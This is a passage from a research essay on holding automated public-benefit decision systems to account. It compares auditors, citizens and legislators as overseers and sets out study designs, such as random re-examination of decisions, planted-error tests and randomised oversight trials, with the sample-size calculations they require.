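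The two kinds of evidence also differ on whether account holders have more effect together. Most cancelled systems faced several critics at once, which suggests that account holders need one another, though surviving systems may have had just as many critics. In the Indonesian villages, citizens added nothing once auditors were coming. Villagers who look for missing gravel partly repeat the auditors' work. They might add more by doing something auditors can't, such as re-electing or dismissing a village head after reading an audit.

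Olken's audit findings also seem to contradict Tetlock's, because village officials knew what the auditors wanted to see and still stole less. This may be because theft and poor judgement are different problems. A predictable inspector with a checklist gives someone tempted to steal a reason not to, but may only encourage someone who trusts a faulty model to fill in the right boxes rather than think again.

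AI systems can go wrong because officials hide a problem or because they miss it in good faith. The officials who hid the legal advice on Robodebt knew what they were doing, so they might have been deterred if they had been almost certain that someone would read the original documents. The official who confirms 410 euros in good faith has nothing to hide, but she is more likely to notice the one-off payment if she knows in advance that someone whose preferences she doesn't know may ask her to explain the figure.

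The clearest pattern in the evidence is that accountability seems to have more effect when it begins early. In Java, the announcement of an audit seems to have reduced theft even in villages that no auditor had yet visited. Accountability improves judgement mainly when people know about it before they decide, and some owners who published their plans early dropped an algorithm before using it. An account holder who steps in after a system has been running for years faces an agency that has past decisions to defend and a budget that depends on those decisions.

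## What studies would settle the comparison?

A fair comparison requires knowing how many wrong decisions a system makes, including those nobody has challenged. Appeals are too rare to show this, a point *Due Process on Hold* (2026) also makes about SNAP, the US food benefit programme. Researchers can instead re-examine a random sample of past decisions or plant errors. Either method lets them score citizens, experts and political leaders on the same errors.

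### Re-examining random decisions

For the housing model, researchers might draw 1,000 decisions at random. Two caseworkers who can't see the model's figure would each calculate the payment from the law and the claimant's bank statements, and a third would settle disagreements. If they found 100 wrong payments, the error rate would be about 10%, and the researchers could then trace each error. They might find that appeals had corrected six, an audit report had described the fault behind 40, and a member of parliament had got one fixed. They would also count how many of the 900 correct payments citizens, experts and political leaders had each wrongly disputed.

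American states already do much of this for unemployment insurance, whether or not software played a part in the decision. Independent state investigators check weekly random samples of paid and denied claims, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026). *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) explains that the checks include new interviews and that each state checks at least 150 denials a year for each of three kinds of reason. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper.

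The programme also calculates a second rate, which leaves out improper denials that an appeal or the agency itself had already corrected. An example report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for a state labelled "ZZ", gives the two rates as 11.55% and 10.55% for denials based on earnings. On those figures, appeals or the agency had already corrected about one improper denial in twelve. A sample taken soon after the denials would miss later appeals, so researchers would have to check the same cases again after a year or two.

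The sample of 128 denials gives a margin of error of almost six percentage points either way. To get within two points, investigators would have to re-examine about 1,000 denials.

The studies also need the same definition of an error. In 2023, 97% of California's earnings-based denials contained an error, but only 26% were improper. Most of the others involved a faulty procedure that didn't change the outcome. A court might care about every error, while a claimant who needs the money would care mainly about the improper denials.

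A Swedish case shows why the sample must be random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes data on 6,129 investigations of parents who had claimed benefits while caring for sick children. A model selected 5,082 of the parents, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. Without the random sample, the agency could have argued that the model selected women more often because they made more mistakes.

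But random samples don't guarantee sound conclusions. The same agency classed every sampled application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, although nobody had established intent. Someone independent of the agency should therefore both write the definitions and do the checking.

Such a benchmark could also test automated auditors. In *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022) trained seven models on 16 years of the American audit data. All were relatively poor at spotting underpayments, the kind of error that hurts the housing claimant. Giving underpayments more weight helped, but the best model then got worse at recognising overpayments and correct decisions.

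*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed here, because it tests two kinds of review on the same simulated errors. When the AI missed more errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions met their target with AI-only review and 25 with a combination of AI and ordinary human review. Even when the AI found every error it could, the combination did better (27 jurisdictions against 21), because people could catch errors in cases the AI had not flagged. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that 80% of the AI's flags are correct.

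### Planting errors

Auditors can also test an agency with invented applicants. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, applied for subsidised health insurance for 20 fictitious people. According to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), 18 still had cover in September 2025. GAO warns that this result can't be generalised to everyone enrolled. The test detects only wrong approvals. To find underpayments, an auditor would have to invent applicants entitled to more than the system gives them.

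To test the account holders, researchers could prepare 200 housing files, put a known error in 40, and give identical copies to auditors, a panel of claimants, tribunal judges and the staff of a parliamentary committee. They would then measure each group's detection rate and false-alarm rate. They could also let some groups rerun the model, to test whether access matters more than training.

Experts might do worse than expected. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a study in which a medical journal planted nine major errors in research papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of the errors on average.

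People may also look harder when they know they're being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a Houston laboratory dealt with this. Its quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invented names and offences, copied the police's packaging, and submitted the test samples through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 they submitted 973. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

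An audit office could hide invented files among real ones in the same way. A fake appeal is harder to justify, because it would deceive a judge and take up a hearing that a real claimant needs. Judges could instead review altered copies of closed cases outside working hours.

Tests with planted errors cover only the faults their designers thought of, and they measure only detection. Researchers also need to study real oversight to learn whether an account holder would have looked for faults at all and whether anyone would have acted on what it found.

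### Four designs

| Design | Treatment | Main outcome | Unit of assignment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised help with appeals | A chatbot, adviser or lawyer | Money recovered and time taken | Person | People without the offer may find help elsewhere |
| Randomised oversight | An audit, a citizen panel or reports to legislators | Error rate in a random sample of decisions | Office | Needs many offices, which may share one model |
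| Staggered laws | A new oversight power that starts earlier in some places | Change in the error rate | Region or country, chosen by lawmakers | Early adopters may differ from late ones |
| Matched case studies | None; researchers compare existing systems | Whether and when someone corrected the fault and repaid people | None | Hidden differences between the matched systems |

Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) have already tested AI help with appeals in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*. They gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website with information and evidence for challenging their property tax. Half also got an AI chatbot. Access to the chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The gain seemed smaller among less-advantaged households, which is a concern if agencies expect chatbots to make appeals fairer.

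The result is about filing appeals, not winning them. The participants were also unusually interested in appealing, since *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* recruited them with 45,200 postcards. The gain may not carry over to small underpayments, because *My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025), an earlier field experiment, found that both the expected savings and the trouble of filing affect whether people appeal.

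J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* summarises a trial in Massachusetts with 207 people who had asked a student legal service for help. An offer of representation didn't measurably improve their chances of winning, and it delayed decisions by 16 days on average. But 90% of the people with an offer had representation, and 39% of those without one found it elsewhere, so the comparison captured only about half the effect of having a representative. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points in the chances of winning, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

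Researchers can learn little about auditors or politicians from appeals trials. To study those groups, they would have to assign oversight to whole offices, which field experiments outside AI show is possible on a large scale. Raffler (2022), in *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, worked with 260 local governments in Uganda to strengthen politicians' oversight of officials. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, reports that training and financial information improved the politicians' knowledge. Lagunes (2019), in *Guardians of Accountability*, randomly assigned half of 200 district governments in Peru to civil-society oversight with the explicit support of the relevant authority. J-PAL reports that Brazil had conducted 2,241 audits by 2015 in municipalities the government chose by lottery.

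Politicians, citizens and auditors have each had a large field test, but in different countries and with different outcomes. A single trial could randomly assign offices to an announced audit, a citizen panel, regular reports to legislators, or the usual arrangements. Some offices should get two kinds of oversight at once, because testing each kind alone would miss overlap like that which the reanalysis of Olken's trial found between auditors and citizens.

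Shared software is a bigger obstacle. If all the offices use one housing model and an audit in Office A gets it repaired, the payments in Office B improve too, and the audit appears to have had no effect. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends randomising whole groups when researchers can't limit an algorithm's effects to individuals. Here each group would have to include every office that uses the same model, which might mean a whole city or state. A trial within one agency could still test how carefully officials check the model's figures.

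Where nobody will agree to a lottery, new laws may provide a comparison. Suppose the share of wrong decisions falls from 12% to 9% in regions where an audit law has taken effect, and from 12% to 11% in regions where it hasn't. The law's estimated effect is a reduction of two percentage points, assuming both groups of regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* used a reform that replaced auditors chosen by local politicians with randomly assigned ones, and that took effect at different times in different municipalities.

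The EU's duty to tell people about high-risk AI will begin on the same day everywhere, so researchers can't compare countries that start early with countries that start late. But member states have appointed their supervisory authorities at different times, and researchers could compare countries by those dates instead. A country that is late to appoint its authority may also run its benefits agencies worse, though, which would skew the comparison. Researchers would need to collect random samples of decisions soon, because they can't reconstruct a baseline once the rules have changed people's behaviour.

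Matched case studies are the cheapest of the four and the best suited to rare events such as a royal commission. They have to start from a list of systems rather than scandals. Johnson and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents, among other sources, so the algorithms they found had generally already drawn criticism. Canada's federal AI register, the subject of *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), would be a better starting point, although researchers would have to search contracts and budgets for systems it omits. For each system that newspapers had criticised, they would find another of similar size, age and purpose that nobody had challenged, then re-examine a random sample of decisions from both.

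Studies should also record each attempt to hold a system to account as a separate case. Stewart's table of cases lists Robodebt once, as a success in 2023 with full access to evidence. That describes how it ended but leaves out the ombudsman, the Senate committee and the hundreds of tribunal rulings that had failed to stop it.

### How large the studies must be

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding one if it doesn't (5% significance). These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on a standard normal curve, and sample-size formulas use the square of their sum, (0.84 + 1.96)² = 7.84.

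The gap between citizens and political leaders in the Chinese preference experiment was 0.087 standard deviations. To detect it between two independent groups, a study needs

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.087² ≈ 2,070 people in each group.

Fewer would do if each person rated several versions. For a gap of 0.2, 392 in each group would be enough.

For an outcome with two possible values, such as whether someone appeals, the formula uses the two rates. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, a study needs

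n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680 people in each group.

By the same formula, the Dallas trial would have needed about 470 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase it found. It had about 320, which gave it a chance of roughly two in three.

Assigning whole offices takes far more decisions, because decisions from one office resemble each other. The same manager trains the staff, for instance. If the correlation within an office is 0.05 and researchers check 200 decisions in each, they have to multiply the sample by

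1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95.

The required sample rises from 680 people to about 7,500 in each group, or 38 offices with 200 files checked in each. Checking more files per office would barely reduce the number of offices, since even an unlimited number of files would require 35 per group. With 50 files per office, researchers would need 48 offices per group but would check only 2,400 decisions instead of 7,600.

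These figures are for comparing one kind of oversight with none. Comparing two account holders with each other takes many more offices. Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong without extra oversight, 8% with a citizen panel and 6% with an audit. At 200 decisions per office, 40 offices per group would be enough to show that the audit works, but showing that it works better than the panel would take about 140 per group. Few countries have that many offices with separate software, so researchers would have to combine several countries or measure each office's error rate beforehand to reduce the noise.

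A trial this large will produce many outcomes, so researchers should register the main one in advance. Many journals already require this for field experiments, according to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*. The chatbot trial in *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* has a public registration (Holz, 2026) from May 2026, the month the trial ran.

### A better preference experiment

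The scenario should contain a real failure, such as an agency that has underpaid 3,000 people by 150 euros a month for a year. Respondents should also learn what each account holder can do. Experts, citizens and politicians would each appear in some versions where they could only publish a report and in others where they could order back payments. If respondents rate experts with strong powers above citizens with weak ones, people care more about getting a result than about who obtains it.

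Researchers could also tell respondents what share of the mistakes each account holder caught in the planted-error tests. This would show whether people still prefer a citizens' panel after hearing, for example, that auditors find twice as many mistakes.

Researchers should run the same experiment in several countries, including some where experts are more independent of the government than in China. This is expensive. To detect whether the gap between citizens and politicians differs by 0.087 between two countries, they need about 4,140 people in each group, twice as many as they need to detect a gap of that size within one country. They might reasonably decide that differences this small aren't worth the cost and design the study to detect larger ones.

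These studies should also keep as many respondents as possible. Wang and colleagues dropped 578 people who failed an attention check. If some versions were harder to follow than others, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Asking the check question before respondents see their version would avoid this.

### Withholding oversight

A randomised trial leaves some people without oversight that might have helped them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses this problem for a planned trial of algorithms that allocate rental aid. The trial would turn away eligible applicants who would otherwise have received money.

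Oversight trials needn't go that far, because they can add to the rights everyone already has. If auditors have time for only 40 of 80 offices, a lottery is at least as fair as letting a manager choose. In a "stepped-wedge" trial, every office eventually gets the audit and chance decides only the order. The Massachusetts legal service gave people without an offer the phone numbers of other providers, which was decent but weakened the comparison. Extra help can also have drawbacks, since the people it was meant to benefit in that trial waited longer for a decision.

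Leaving a known error alone is harder to justify. If researchers discover that the claimant should get 560 euros, they should tell the agency immediately, whichever group her office belongs to. The agency may then look for similar mistakes in the comparison group, which could make the audit seem less effective than it is. Researchers can limit the problem by re-examining most of the sample only at the end, though some people will then wait longer for their money.

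### Getting agencies to take part

Some public bodies willingly cooperate with researchers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, came out of a collaboration with the judges and staff of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Default judgments are rulings against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit, so errors in them may easily go unchallenged.

The Swedish benefits agency was much less open. Lighthouse Reports spent three years asking it for information, and at one point it refused to release figures it had already published. The journalists got their data from the agency's supervisor instead. If only agencies like the Los Angeles court volunteer, a trial will mostly measure oversight of organisations that don't mind it, and oversight probably matters more in those that do. Participation in the American unemployment checks is mandatory, and Brazil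 used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. A legislature that wants a reliable comparison may therefore have to make random checks mandatory.

### Results that go out of date

The Swedish data were from 2017, but the journalists did not publish their findings until November 2024. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency later suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened. A three-year trial could similarly produce a precise estimate for software that is no longer in use.

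Researchers can slow this down by agreeing with the agency to keep one version of the model throughout. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, recommends such "pinned" versions, along with tests of what human reviewers decide. But an agency shouldn't keep a version it knows is underpaying people. If it has to update the model, it should update all groups on the same day and save the old version.

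Other conditions can change too. Access to Justice Lab's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* discusses a trial during which an emergency housing fund ran out. The researchers could learn from this when lawyers help most, but only because they had a comparison group both before and after the fund ran out. Officials may also treat a model's advice differently after seeing it many times, which is why *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines how trials should measure effects over time.

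Planted errors are the easiest part to keep current. Researchers could run the same 200 housing files through each new version of the model within days, and give auditors and claimants a new set of errors whenever the model's typical mistakes change.
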